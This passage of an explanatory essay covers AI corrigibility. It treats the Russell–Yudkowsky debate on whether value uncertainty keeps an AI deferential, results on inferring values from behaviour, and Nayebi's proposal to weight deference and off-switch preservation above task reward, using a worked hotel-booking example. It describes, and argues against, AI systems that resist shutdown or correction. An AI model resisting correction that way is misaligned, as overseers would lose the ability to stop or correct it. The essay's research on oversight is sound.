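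In the article's debate between Russell and Yudkowsky, Russell replied that the example works only because the AI's initial beliefs rule out everything people actually want. An AI that gave some probability to every possible set of values would keep learning and stay cautious while it was unsure. Staying switched on to gather evidence is also an action, so if staying on might do harm, the AI should ask permission for that too. And if the AI's final estimate were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably be much better off than without the AI.

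Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects to find no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would lead an AI to values far from human ones. In his view, even a perfect rule would produce an AI that does what people want but does not let them correct it.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no further evidence would correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem on inferring values from behavior suggests that it could. If several sets of values explain everything people do, the evidence may never favor the true one over the others, even if the AI gives it some probability at the start. Russell's 99.9% figure also depends on small errors in the estimated values causing only small losses. Simulations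 by Milli and colleagues show that a robot can do worse than an obedient one if its model leaves out something people care about.

Others reply that this is a problem with learning values, not with deference. An AI with the right values would resist shutdown only when shutdown was a mistake, so developers should focus on getting the values right. That is true, but developers want an off switch because they can't be sure they have succeeded. Uncertainty may still be useful as a stopgap, because it makes an AI cautious while it has a lot to learn about people.

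### Fixing the right to overrule by rule

The best statistical weight on a human judgment should usually shrink as a model becomes more accurate, as it did in the temperature example, but people's right to overrule the model doesn't have to. A company could give an editor's opinion almost no weight when its fact-checker estimates whether a sentence is true, and still let her block any verdict from publication.

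*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes building deference to people into an AI's goals. The AI gets separate scores for deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights on these scores are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer.

Here is a simplified version with only the first and last scores. Suppose the assistant gets +1 for asking Alice and −1 for booking without asking, and this score has a weight of 100. Asking is then worth 200 points more than not asking. If the hotel's value is between −90 and 90, the assistant can gain at most 90 points on the task by not asking, in the case where Alice would have refused a hotel worth 90 to her. It will therefore ask, however sure it is about the hotel and however unreliable it considers Alice.

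The next table shows the losses the rule causes and prevents. The assistant believes the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. In the last column, that belief is wrong and the true range is −90 to 10. If the assistant is free to decide, it books the hotel in every case shown, whatever Alice says.

| Who decides | Average value if the assistant's belief is right | Average value if its belief is backwards |
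|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 40 | −40 |
| Alice, wrong 2% of the time | 39.7 | −0.3 |
| Alice, wrong 20% of the time | 32.3 | −7.7 |

If Alice is wrong 2% of the time, giving her the final say loses 0.3 points when the assistant is right and gains almost 40 when the assistant's belief is backwards, so the rule is worth having if the chance of a backwards belief is above 0.8%. If she is wrong 20% of the time, that chance has to be above 19%.

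An assistant that correctly allowed for the possibility that its beliefs were backwards would ask Alice even without a rule requiring it to. The rule matters when the assistant underestimates that possibility, which is also the situation that worries Yudkowsky.

The rule does more harm if people use it badly. An editor who blocks every verdict she disagrees with will often block correct ones if the AI is more accurate than she is. The hotel example also assumes that doing nothing is harmless, but stopping a car on a highway is dangerous. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. A workable rule therefore has to specify who can overrule the system and what it should do when they tell it to stop.

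A right to overrule also doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that a fully correctable AI can still do harm on average, and that an AI that resists correction can be beneficial on average. In Nayebi's design, the AI benefits people if shutting it down isn't harmful on average and people stop it whenever they should expect, given what they know, that its action would be worse than shutting down. People will find this harder to judge as AI systems do more work that people can't check.

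The proof also assumes an agent that maximizes its scores, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously makes them do this. Nayebi's results allow for small errors in the learned scores and in the AI's planning, but developers would still need to train a system to recognize what counts as deferring or telling the truth in unfamiliar situations. If it learned this from human labels, it could pick up the labelers' systematic errors about deference and honesty too.

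A rule inside the AI would not stop its developers from ignoring people. Coyne warns that a company could advertise its raters as independent while its own staff still make the decisions, which would make the raters appear responsible for any harm. If a public panel is supposed to have the final say, its decisions must bind the company as well as the AI.
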